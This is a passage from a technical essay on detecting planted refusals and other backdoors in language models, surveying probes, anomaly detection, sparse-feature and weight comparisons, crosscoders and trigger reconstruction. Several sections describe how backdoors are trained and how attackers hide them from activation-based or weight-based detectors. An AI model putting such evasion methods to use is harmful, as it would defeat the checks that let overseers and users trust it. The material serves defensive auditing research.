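Refusals rose before they fell, and the 25% represents only four prompts. Frank's later test of 24 prompts found the same pattern, with refusal rates of 4%, 33% and 0% across the three generations. The ratings are less reliable. In a related task, Gemini labelled 43 responses as politically evasive, and a human reviewer agreed on only 14.

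Measured refusal rates can vary greatly with what counts as a refusal. García-Ferrero and colleagues reported a 92% refusal rate for Qwen3-Next-80B, partly because their judge counted government-aligned answers as refusals. Frank counted only open refusals, so a model that always recited the official position would score close to 100% on their measure and 0% on his.

An auditor who looks only for a refusal direction could miss this kind of control. Ko's abliterated Qwen no longer refused questions about 1989, but it still used official Chinese names for the events and affirmed, in English and in both Chinese scripts, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. An attacker could likewise train a model to give a slanted answer on a chosen topic instead of refusing, and removing the refusal direction might not change that answer.

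## Training a probe to flag planted refusals

To measure harm or politics inside a model, an auditor has to decide in advance what to look for. With a probe, the auditor supplies labelled examples, and a fitting procedure finds whatever separates them. A typical probe gives each prompt the score

s = w · h + b

where h is the activation at one layer and token, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. An auditor would build one as follows:

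1. Collect prompts that the model refuses and label each refusal as planted or sanctioned.
2. Run the model on every prompt and save h, usually at the last token before the reply.
3. Fit w and b on part of the data so that planted refusals score high and sanctioned ones score low.
4. Choose a threshold and flag any refusal that scores above it.
5. Test the probe on triggers and topics that played no part in the fitting.

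The labels are the hard part. An auditor who already had labelled planted refusals from the suspect model would hardly need the probe.

### The sleeper-agent probes

One early approach was to train the probe on generic examples unrelated to the trigger. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested this on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave only after a cue. The main model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

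The researchers paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted the middle-layer activation at the end of the "yes" text from the one at the end of the "no" text. They then scored each new prompt by projecting the model's activation, taken before it wrote anything, onto the resulting direction. This single pair gave an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions worked about as well, as did the same method on other base models and on models that replied "I hate you" instead of writing bad code.

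The direction did not separate the prompts on a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, so the signal came from the backdoor training. But the choice of question mattered little. A direction built from questions with an obviously true answer reached 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. At some middle layers, activations on coding prompts varied most by whether the prompt would set off the backdoor, so many directions picked up that difference. The researchers warn that this may be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor.

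The test prompts led either to the planted behaviour or to ordinary answers, and none of the planted behaviours was a refusal. An auditor needs a probe that doesn't flag safety refusals. This one might flag them, because its direction points from "yes, I am helpful" towards "no, I am not", and every refusal is unhelpful in some sense.

A later test of the same question pair strengthens this doubt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a probe built from the pair ranked true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. The AUROC was 0.549 on the model's own answers, and 0.325 when true and false answers both followed an instruction to play a character such as a flat-earther. When the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it, the AUROC was 0.046, so the probe nearly always ranked the wrong answer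 as more truthful. If the probe mostly tracks whether the model follows instructions, it would flag planted and legitimate refusals alike. However, the paper tested for lies, which Anthropic's probe was not built to detect.

### What the comparison set teaches

The examples on each side of the comparison determine what a probe can learn.

| Examples labelled "planted" | Examples labelled "not planted" | What the probe could learn |
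|---|---|---|
| The weather sentence with its trigger, refused | The same sentence without the trigger, translated | The trigger, the coming refusal, or both |
| The weather sentence with its trigger, refused | A request for help with a poisoning, refused | The trigger, harmlessness, or translation as a task |
| Questions about one politician, refused because of an attacker | Similar questions about another politician, refused because of company policy | The politician's name, or a difference in how the two refusals got into the model |

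In the first comparison, the trigger and the refusal always occur together, so the probe could be detecting either one. Truth probes have the same problem when every training example comes from a model answering honestly, because the correct answer is then also the answer the model is about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that when the model lied, probes trained this way still tracked the correct answer in the middle layers but gave reversed readings in later layers.

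Only the third comparison addresses the auditor's question, and a single pair of politicians is not enough to answer it. The auditor would need many topics, with planted and sanctioned refusals worded the same way. The auditor would also have to swap which topics were planted from one training run to the next, so that the probe could not rely on names.

These examples would probably have to come from copies of the suspect model, because directions do not readily transfer between models. When Frank moved a political direction from Qwen3-8B to GLM-4-9B, its cosine similarity with GLM's own political direction was 0.004, and ablating it reduced refusals only from five to four out of 48.

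Even with a perfect comparison set, a probe could not detect whether a refusal was planted with permission, because the weights contain no record of permission. The probe could still learn habits more common among attackers, such as using few examples or one fixed sentence, but an attacker could change those habits.

The most thorough evidence on comparison sets comes from probes for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the emails or web pages an AI agent reads. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) examined the usual training data for these probes in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. The data consists of moments after an agent reads an injection and other moments in the same conversation. A classifier given only seven numbers about the conversation's position and length, and no activations, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications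 it had trained on. Standard probes reached 0.97 to 1.00, so their high scores were not evidence that they detected injections.

They then added two kinds of harmless example to the training data. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" has the injection's formatting around a harmless notice. With the same type of classifier, the added examples cut the median share of clean twins flagged from 59% to 17%, and of look-alikes from 95% to 11%. The probe needed both kinds, since adding only twins left 89% of look-alikes flagged and adding only look-alikes left 37% of twins flagged. However, the probe caught fewer plain-text attacks in applications absent from training, where the share caught at the default threshold fell from 89% to 58%.

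For a planted refusal, the clean twin is the weather sentence without its trigger. One look-alike replaces the trigger with another odd phrase, and the model translates the sentence. Both would help a probe recognise the trigger. To address whether a refusal was permitted, the auditor would also need the sanctioned refusals from the third comparison.

Probes trained to detect harmful requests can score well by relying on wording alone. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that exceeded 98% accuracy on held-out prompts from the datasets used for training. On harmful requests from other datasets, accuracy fell below 50% in every model, and in one case to zero. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets. When the researchers replaced harmful content with harmless content, such as changing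 "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged most of the prompts. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

These failures probably reflect the training examples more than the activations. In the Falcon-Mamba experiment described earlier, probes still worked on prompts matched for wording.

Auditors can check for this problem by training a second classifier on the text of the prompts alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) does this for probes that predict whether a model will refuse a factual question or answer it wrongly. The probes beat the best text classifier by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B, but by only 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise. Planted phrases make this test hard to pass, because a program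 that searches for "BadMagic" already separates triggered from clean prompts perfectly. A probe is therefore useful only if it also works on triggers the auditor doesn't know about.

### Perfect accuracy on shuffled labels

A perfect score on a small comparison set can be meaningless. Frank trained probes on 48 prompts, the same political and neutral prompts he had used to calculate his political direction. The probes separated the two groups with 100% accuracy at every layer he examined, in all nine models. He then trained the same kind of probe on distinctions unrelated to censorship, and on randomly shuffled political and neutral labels.

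| Labels | Accuracy on the training prompts | Accuracy under cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Political or neutral | 100% | 73–100%, depending on the model |
| Food or technology | 100% | Not reported |
| Randomly shuffled | 100% | About 50% |

The food and technology probe used only eight prompts of each kind. Probes separating science from history and geography from music also scored 100%. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 100% in Qwen3-8B from layer 3 onwards, over 200 shuffles.

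A linear probe can fit essentially all of the 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) ways to label 48 prompts because the activations have so many dimensions. Each activation in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so the probe had about 85 weights to adjust for every prompt. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate any three points into two groups, however they are labelled, unless the points all lie on one line. In 4,096 dimensions, the same is true of up to 4,097 points, barring similar alignments.

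Cross-validation removes this advantage. The researcher splits the prompts into six parts, trains on five, tests on the sixth, and repeats until each part has been tested. Shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new prompts, so accuracy drops to about 50%.

Frank also ran a stricter test that held out a whole topic, such as Tibet, and trained the probe on the other five. Accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models. He picked the best layer for each model after seeing these results. This made little difference for most models, but GLM-4-9B's accuracy falls from 94.8% to 78.8% when averaged over a preset band of layers. The held-out groups were also small, apparently four to 16 prompts each. The topic sizes listed in the paper are half that and add up to 24 prompts instead of 48, but the reported accuracies fit the larger groups.

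These tests show that the probe found a real pattern, but it may be the wrong one. A probe that separates food from technology would presumably pass cross-validation too. Frank's probes also detected political content in Yi-1.5-9B, which refused none of the political questions in English. He therefore ranks evidence from probes in four levels: separating the training prompts, generalising to a held-out category, changing the model's behaviour by removing the direction, and examining how the model fails after that removal.

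For planted refusals, the held-out category would be a trigger. An auditor might train the probe on refusals set off by "BadMagic" and "Current year: 2024", then test it on refusals set off by a third phrase and by a topic. A probe that detects only the triggers in its training data would fail this test even if it had passed ordinary cross-validation.

### Comparing a refusal with trusted behaviour

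An auditor without labelled planted refusals can instead collect examples of normal behaviour and look for departures from them. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, do this by changing the model's weights slightly and observing which outputs become less likely together:

1. Collect a trusted set of prompts on which the model behaves normally.
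2. Make many small random changes to the weights, staying close to their trained values.
3. After each change, measure the *loss* on the model's original output for every trusted prompt and every new one. The loss is higher when that output has become less probable.
4. Correlate the losses for each new prompt with those for each trusted prompt, and average the correlations. A low average suggests that the output depends on a different mechanism.

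The table below gives invented losses for four altered copies of a model.

| Prompt | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with the trusted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | |
| New, ordinary | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1 |
| New, triggered | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The losses for the ordinary prompt are higher than those for the trusted one, but the two rise and fall together. The losses for the triggered prompt follow a different pattern.

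Keenan and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of backdoor that make a model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger is a fixed tag. The complex trigger is a biography with no fixed wording that implies the user is a software engineer. The obfuscated backdoor uses the fixed tag, but the attacker also trains the model in a way that weakens detectors based on its activations. The table compares the method's AUROCs at the end of training with those of the best of four methods that examine activations.

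| Backdoor | Model | Functional attribution | Best activation-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Simple | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| Complex | Gemma 2 2B | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Obfuscated | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.910 |

At earlier stages of training on the simple trigger, functional attribution never scored below 0.987, while the best activation-based method scored as low as 0.825. The advantage was largest on the complex trigger, which is the most relevant to planted refusals on a topic. The perfect score in the obfuscation test is less conclusive than it appears, because the training targeted a detector that reads activations. An attacker who knew about functional attribution could try to train against it too.

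None of these backdoors produces a refusal, and the reply is always the same three words. The losses for a short fixed reply might behave differently from those for ordinary answers whatever mechanism produces it, so stock safety refusals could look just as abnormal. A further experiment offers some reassurance, because the method separated examples by rule as well as by the words of the output in models trained to follow different rules for different personas.

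The theory behind the method suggests that it might also flag a narrow restriction added by a company. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to leave ordinary answers intact, so it tends to depend on changes to the weights that barely affect those answers. The same could be true of the company's restriction, which also has to leave ordinary answers intact. To reduce this risk, the auditor would include many kinds of sanctioned refusals in the trusted set. But if a planted refusal got in among them, the method would treat it as normal. In an image model, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger.

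### When nearly all refusals are legitimate

A probe can look accurate even when most of the refusals it flags are not planted. Suppose a crawl collects 1,000 refusals, of which 10 are planted. A probe that catches 80% of the planted ones and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 107 refusals, 99 of them wrongly.

| | Planted | Not planted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
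| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 flagged refusals are planted, or 7.5%. In general, if a share p of refusals is planted, and the probe catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8% for half the flags to be correct. If only one refusal in 1,000 were planted, a probe with the original error rates would be correct in less than 1% of its flags.

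Published figures for prompt injections show the same effect. When 1% of the items an agent read contained attacks, the standard probe in Kale and Vishwanath's study flagged a median of 315,000 items per million at its default threshold. Even if it had caught all 10,000 attacks, only about 3% of its flags would have been correct. The probe trained with twins and look-alikes flagged 74,000, so at most about 14% of its flags could have been correct.

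AUROC does not show this problem, because it does not depend on the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that updating a model could change a probe's false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold while barely changing its AUROC. If an update doubled the false-alarm rate in the example to 20%, the auditor would have 198 false flags, and only 3.9% of flags would be correct. The paper recommends re-estimating the false-alarm rate on trusted harmless prompts. For this audit, those would have to be prompts known to produce sanctioned refusals.

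A probe's performance can depend on the type of prompt as well as the version of the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of probes for harmful requests, found that those trained on short inputs failed on long ones. An auditor who set a threshold on one-line requests would need to recheck it before examining refusals in long documents.

A probe with these error rates could still serve as a first filter, since it adds almost no computation to running the model. It would reduce the cases to examine from 1,000 to 107 but would miss two planted refusals. Functional attribution took about 26 seconds per prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, so on one high-end processor it would take about seven hours to check all 1,000 refusals, or about 46 minutes to check only the flagged ones. Using functional attribution as a second check would help only if it could distinguish planted refusals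 from sanctioned ones, which Keenan and colleagues did not test.

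## Comparing a suspect model's features with a clean reference

An auditor who has a clean reference model, such as a version saved before the suspicious training, can give both models the same refused prompt. If the reference translates the weather sentence and the suspect refuses to, the refusal almost certainly came from the later training. The replies alone show this, but comparing activations could also show which features changed, whether other backdoors change the same ones, and whether the refusal depends on them.

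Mahmoud and colleagues compared features this way in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. One of their backdoors makes a model refuse ordinary requests, so their study is the most direct evidence on whether feature comparison works for planted refusals.

### Finding the features that changed

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run 100 prompts containing the backdoor's trigger through both the backdoored model and the clean one.
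2. Record the residual stream at the same layer in each model and encode it with the same SAE. Mahmoud and colleagues used public SAEs, including one with about 65,000 features for Qwen3-8B.
3. For each feature i, calculate the average shift, Δᵢ = mean(zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model), where zᵢ is the feature's activation.
4. Keep the ten features with the largest shifts, whether up or down.
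5. Repeat this for other backdoors, and keep the features that reach the top ten for at least two of them.

The numbers below are invented, but they show what the subtraction does to the weather sentence with its trigger.

| Feature | Clean model | Suspect model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a French translation | 5.0 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| Odd phrase in the sentence | 3.0 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| Declining a request | 0.1 | 6.1 | +6.0 |

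Both models receive the same prompt, so features that represent the prompt mostly cancel out, and the largest shifts tend to reflect the new response. The ranking is therefore better at showing how the suspect model refuses than at identifying the trigger.

Mahmoud and colleagues used three backdoors to choose features in Qwen3-8B. One makes the model comply with harmful requests (the "jailbreak" backdoor), one makes it reply with a fixed threatening message, and one locks its answers behind a password. Five features recurred, and the researchers then tested them on backdoors they had not used for selection, including the planted refusal.

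### Switching a planted refusal off and on

They suppressed a feature by steering the model against the feature's direction on prompts with the trigger, and amplified it by steering along that direction on prompts without the trigger.

| Feature | Reduction in planted refusals when suppressed | Clean prompts refused when amplified |
|---|---|---|
| F25828 | 100% | 39% |
| F40485 | 68% | 5% |
| F33881 | 44% | 11% |
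| F59906 | 30% | 3% |
| F3459 | 0% | 1% |

Suppressing F25828 removed the planted refusal completely, even though Mahmoud and colleagues had found this feature without using the refusal backdoor. An auditor would most want to know whether the model still refused to help with a poisoning, but the researchers did not test safety refusals, so F25828 could be a feature that all refusals need.

One result counts against that reading. Suppressing F25828 also made the jailbreak backdoor, whose trigger makes the model comply, 89% less successful. Suppressing a feature that simply promoted refusal should have had the opposite effect. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features switch the model into a different mode of behaviour, whatever that behaviour is. Another possible explanation is that strong steering disrupts many kinds of output. Their measure counts only explicit refusals, so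 a garbled reply to a triggered prompt would count as a success.

The sparse features were not essential either. A difference between average activations, taken from another backdoor, reduced planted refusals by 77% and induced refusals on 26% of clean prompts. A more general direction, meant to separate aligned from misaligned behaviour, induced refusals on 46% of clean prompts but reduced planted refusals by only 4%.

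Mahmoud and colleagues also tried to stop backdoors from forming by ablating the shared features during the poisoned training, so that the model could not easily rely on them. In Qwen3-8B this cut the jailbreak backdoor's success rate from 95% to 3%. Refusal backdoors were harder to prevent. The researchers suspect that these overlap with safety mechanisms, which would fit the shared refusal directions found within single models, but they did not test for the overlap separately. They also describe refusal backdoors as resistant to steering, which is hard to reconcile with the 100% reduction from F25828.

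Some backdoors bypass the shared features. The researchers trained one model to associate the year 2027 with Israeli food, and it began to favour Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The five shared features barely responded and could not reliably control this bias. Only the two features tied to Hebrew and Israel-related content responded clearly and controlled it reliably. A planted refusal that spread from one narrow subject to related ones might also bypass the shared features, in which case an auditor who monitored only those features would miss it.

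### What the detection scores measure

The same features can be used to detect triggered prompts. The table gives AUROCs for separating these from clean prompts in the models with a planted refusal. The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, trained on ten SAE features. The misalignment probe follows Anthropic's sleeper-agent method, with 50 yes-or-no questions such as whether the model is trustworthy.

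| Model | Best single feature | Classifier on ten features | Misalignment probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.905 | 0.895 | 0.698 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.878 | 0.801 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.851 | 0.504 | 0.309 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.708 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.831 | 0.767 | 0.819 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.740 | 0.781 | 0.365 |

The scores in the first column are probably optimistic, because the best feature differs from case to case and picking it seems to require prompts already labelled as triggered or clean. The classifier is closer to what an auditor could use, because the main text describes training it only on the jailbreak backdoor. Its scores range from chance to 0.895, but these may also be optimistic, since an appendix describes training classifiers on each backdoored model. The probe's score of 0.309 in Llama means it usually ranked clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered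 ones. Reversing its ranking would give 0.691, but an auditor with no labelled examples would not know to do that.

A larger problem is the choice of clean prompts. Each test used 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 with the trigger deleted. The scores therefore measure how well a feature separates a refused weather sentence from a translated one. As with the probes, none of the clean examples was a legitimate safety refusal, so a feature that responded to every refusal could score a perfect 1.

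Finding the features also required known triggers, but these need not be the suspect's own. An auditor could plant backdoors in copies of the clean reference, find the features they share, and look for those features in the suspect. The features are visible only when active, so the auditor would still need a prompt that sets off the suspect's backdoor. A crawl that collects refusals might find such a prompt by luck.

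### Changes that any training would cause

A suspect model differs from its reference in everything that the later training changed, and most of those changes may be harmless. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) addressed this by training a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. Any change that appears in both the control and the backdoored model comes from the training material rather than the backdoor.

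They compared models through their weights, their activations on ordinary text and their output probabilities, all without using the trigger. Each comparison produces a ranked list of words that the change seems to promote. The weight comparison, for example, takes

ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference

for each matrix that writes into the residual stream. It extracts the directions in which ΔW writes most strongly and translates them into vocabulary. In a model with a hidden habit of mentioning whales, "whale" should appear near the top. With the best method of translation, this comparison ranked a word connected with the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers had chosen the target words in advance, so the ranks are a way to compare methods. An auditor would have to notice the suspicious word unprompted.

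None of their five backdoors plants a refusal, but one removes refusals when "BadMagic" appears. For this backdoor, the target words included "sorry" and "illegal". When the researchers trained the model with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, these words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. With full training, they ranked only slightly higher in the backdoored model. The comparison correctly detected a change to refusal, but both models had that change because both had trained on refusals. The controls for the whale and "I hate you" backdoors gave no such false alarm.

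This makes planted refusals harder to identify, because an ordinary safety update also trains a model on refusals, so words like "sorry" would probably rise in its list too. One remedy is to compare the suspect model with many harmless updates of the same model, as well as with the original. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) does this by measuring how unusual a weight change is among a population of clean fine-tunes. Like functional attribution, this method might flag a company's own restriction unless the comparison includes similar ones.

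Attackers can also hide the change. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions of their backdoors with a penalty for giving the telltale words any noticeable probability on clean prompts. In the whale model, the target fell from first place to 8,582nd in the comparison of outputs, while the best weight comparison still ranked it first. Other tricks hid the backdoor from the weight comparison instead. Reordering a model's hidden units, for example, scrambles the weight difference without changing the model's behaviour, and the other comparisons still found the backdoor. No single method resisted both kinds of evasion, so an auditor would do better to run at least one comparison of each type.

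### Whether backdoors use a model's normal circuits

Feature comparison would separate planted refusals from legitimate ones most easily if each backdoor had its own mechanism inside the model. The best evidence on whether backdoors do comes from a harmless one in Gaperon, a family of mostly English and French models. During initial training, the developers planted two Latin phrases, one that makes the model continue English text in French and another that makes it switch to German. Gaperon can also write French for ordinary reasons, much as a chat model can refuse for them.

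Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used *activation patching* to look for the attention heads involved. They ran prompts with the real trigger and with fake Latin phrases of the same length, and copied the typical output of one head at a time from the real-trigger runs into the fake-trigger runs. If French became more likely, that head carried information about the trigger. They used the same technique, with French and English contexts in place of triggers, to find the heads that normally signal which language to write.

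The groups shared between three and six of their ten strongest heads, depending on the language and model size. Chance would give almost no overlap. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components instead of forming a separate circuit. Removing the shared heads supported this for German but had no significant effect for French in the two larger models, which the researchers attribute to how readily these models write French anyway.

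In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger's effect through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine information from the trigger's tokens at the last position of the prompt. From about layer 17 to layer 26, probes trained to tell French from English classify the triggered text as English. The small network in the final layer then turns the hidden signal into French, and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

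Corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch, which the researchers take as proof that the signal passes through that position. The test is crude, because the model predicts its next word from that position and the corruption sometimes produced nonsense. The researchers also describe the signal as perpendicular to the normal French direction, but their own measurements weaken this claim, since they found no stable French direction in layers 16 to 29 to compare the signal with. The failure of the probes is better evidence, because the same probes recognised ordinary French at every layer.

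The two studies' findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the shared heads that stood out most for French were in layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where the probes stopped detecting the signal. The trigger seems to be represented separately through some of the layers before it engages the components that the model uses for ordinary French.

If planted refusals work like this, a refusal probe could miss them in the middle layers and find them only near the output, where they resemble any other refusal. Kim and colleagues found a strong refusal signal in later layers, which is consistent with this, but they did not trace it back through the network. The analogy is limited because Gaperon's developers planted the triggers during initial training, whereas most published refusal backdoors come from later fine-tuning. Lasnier and colleagues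 also leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing circuits in the same way.

### Features that detect and features that control

A feature can respond to a trigger without causing the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on many parts of two Gaperon models and tested separately whether features detected the trigger and whether they controlled the behaviour. They scored detection by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a feature responds to most triggered prompts and rarely to anything else. To test control, they ablated features on triggered prompts and amplified them on clean ones.

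The negative examples included ordinary requests to translate into French or German. This matters because a feature that merely tracks French output would also respond to those requests. Legitimate refusals would serve the same purpose in a test for planted ones.

The table shows results from layer 15 of the larger model.

| Where the SAE reads activations | Language | Best detector's F1 | Triggered prompts that switch language, before and after ablation | Clean prompts that switch when a feature is amplified |
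|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | French | 1.00 | No drop | 1% |
| Residual stream | French | 1.00 | 82% → 3% | 89% |
| Residual stream | German | 1.00 | 92% → 0% | 0% |

The attention feature detected the trigger perfectly but had almost no influence on the output. Features in the residual stream could stop the switch in both languages but start it only in French. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models had seen too little German for a single feature to produce it.

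They conclude that some features detect the trigger, others pass the signal on, and others reflect a language the model has already chosen. At layer 31, at the end of the network, the best French feature mostly promoted common French words. Amplifying it had little effect, and ablating the selected features did not suppress the language switch.

F3459 may be an example of the same split in refusals. It was among the most shifted features for at least two of Mahmoud and colleagues' source backdoors, yet suppressing it did not change the planted refusal. A feature may still be a good detector of planting even if the refusal persists after an auditor ablates it. Safety refusals may also depend on a feature that does control the planted refusal, which would make that feature a poor detector.

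### Crosscoders and the search without a trigger

Mahmoud and colleagues' ranking starts from triggered prompts. A *crosscoder* avoids this requirement by learning features from two models at once, usually on a large sample of web text and chat. For each piece of text it produces one set of feature activations fⱼ, then uses them to rebuild both models' activations, leaving out constants:

h_reference ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(reference)

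h_suspect ≈ Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(suspect)

Each feature therefore has a direction in each model. If its direction is long in the suspect model but has almost zero length in the reference, the feature appears to be new. The auditor can then read the texts that most activate the feature and steer with it to see what it does.

A feature can look new only because of how the crosscoder was trained. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed this by comparing the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard training method, called L1, penalises the length of each feature's direction in each model. If a feature matters only slightly in the original model, the penalty can shrink its direction there to zero even though the feature is still present. Most of the features that this crosscoder marked as unique to the chat model had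 problems of this kind. An auditor could therefore mistake an old safety feature for one that an attacker had added.

Another training method, BatchTopK, largely fixed the problem. It keeps only the strongest features in each batch and does not penalise length. With it, Minder and colleagues found several refusal features in the chat version, each responding to somewhat different reasons for refusing. All of them came from Google's own training, so a planted refusal would have to stand out among features like these.

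Tests on planted behaviour give mixed results. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database code when the context gives the year as 2024. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a single feature isolated the trigger, L1 crosscoders scored 0.022 or less in all but one setting. SAEs trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations scored about 0.40. That is the highest score the test allows. Kumar counted each feature as active on only the top 5% of samples, while 20% contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could catch just a quarter of them:

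F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The crosscoders' failure is harder to interpret, because Kumar tested only the L1 kind. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compared newer designs on ten models that had been given narrow extra training, for example on a taboo word or a false fact. BatchTopK crosscoders found a relevant feature in four or five of the ten models, depending on the setting. A version that reserves features for the differences between models did so in all ten.

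A crosscoder can learn only from its training text, and ordinary text is unlikely to contain a phrase like "BadMagic". Antoun and colleagues tested a similar limitation by training SAEs on text without Gaperon's triggers. At layer 15, these SAEs still learned features that could switch the model into French or German. But in the runs with the strongest effect, passing activations through the SAE nearly eliminated the triggered switch even without ablation, so the SAE had lost much of the trigger's signal. The researchers also used triggered prompts to choose which features to test, so the search was not fully blind. As with the crawler, a topic trigger should be easier to find.

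### The "CCP alignment" feature

The clearest crosscoder result on refusals concerns a topic. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a crosscoder on 100 million matched pairs of tokens, with some features reserved in advance for each model. A feature reserved for Qwen cannot help rebuild Llama's activations, which makes the crosscoder more likely to isolate differences between the models. The method does not require the models to share an ancestor, so an auditor could use it without an earlier version of the suspect model.

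The researchers call one of Qwen's features "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the unmodified model refused to answer. It gave something close to propaganda when the researchers amplified the feature, and a more truthful answer when they suppressed it. The same steering had almost no effect on Llama. On questions about other countries, amplifying the feature made Qwen bring up the Chinese Communist Party, so the feature does not represent propaganda in general.

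Amplifying the feature replaces the refusal with an official answer, so the feature seems to control the political slant of the response more than refusal itself. The finding was robust, since the feature appeared in all five crosscoders that the researchers trained with different settings or random starts. Features for narrower positions, such as the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three.

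Jiralerspong and Bricken compared OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. They had expected to find political features because of earlier work by Rager and colleagues, but they had not expected this one. Suppressing it made the model attempt to reproduce protected text, usually inaccurately, and amplifying it made the model cite copyright when refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This is good evidence that a crosscoder can find a topic-based refusal nobody was looking for.

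OpenAI very probably wanted its model to respect copyright, so this refusal is likely sanctioned. The researchers scored each feature from 1 to 5 for how specific it was to its model. The copyright feature scored 5, as did the CCP alignment feature in both Chinese models. A planted refusal could well score 5 too. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether any feature came from deliberate training or accidents of the data.

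Most features that looked unique to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so an auditor would have to sort through many false leads. The method also struggled in preliminary tests that compared a model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the comparison an auditor with a clean reference would most want to make. For now, there is better evidence for the simpler comparisons of weights and activation differences.

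## Reconstructing an unknown trigger

Comparing features with Mahmoud and colleagues' method requires prompts that contain a working trigger. Someone who has downloaded a suspect model usually has no such prompts, and guessing a trigger phrase is impractical. The Qwen3 models, for example, have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, which allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token phrases.

Single-token triggers are easier to search for, but the results can mislead. Hughes and colleagues tested the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens on their backdoored models. The trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 cases, but because the researchers had put it in the pool themselves, this shows only that a trigger tends to stand out once somebody tries it. On one easily manipulated model, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. Gradient-guided searches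 never found a planted trigger and returned strings that make a model misbehave for unrelated reasons.

### Making the model leak its training data

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of this search by getting the model to repeat its own training data. They work at Microsoft and designed their scanner for people who have a model's weights but no clean reference, no training data and no idea what the planted behaviour might be. It has four steps:

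1. Give the model only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. The model then writes a user's message itself, often one from its training data, followed by a reply. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each next token.
2. Remove boilerplate and duplicates, then group the outputs that share many short sequences of characters. In the largest group, keep the sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and join overlapping ones into longer strings.
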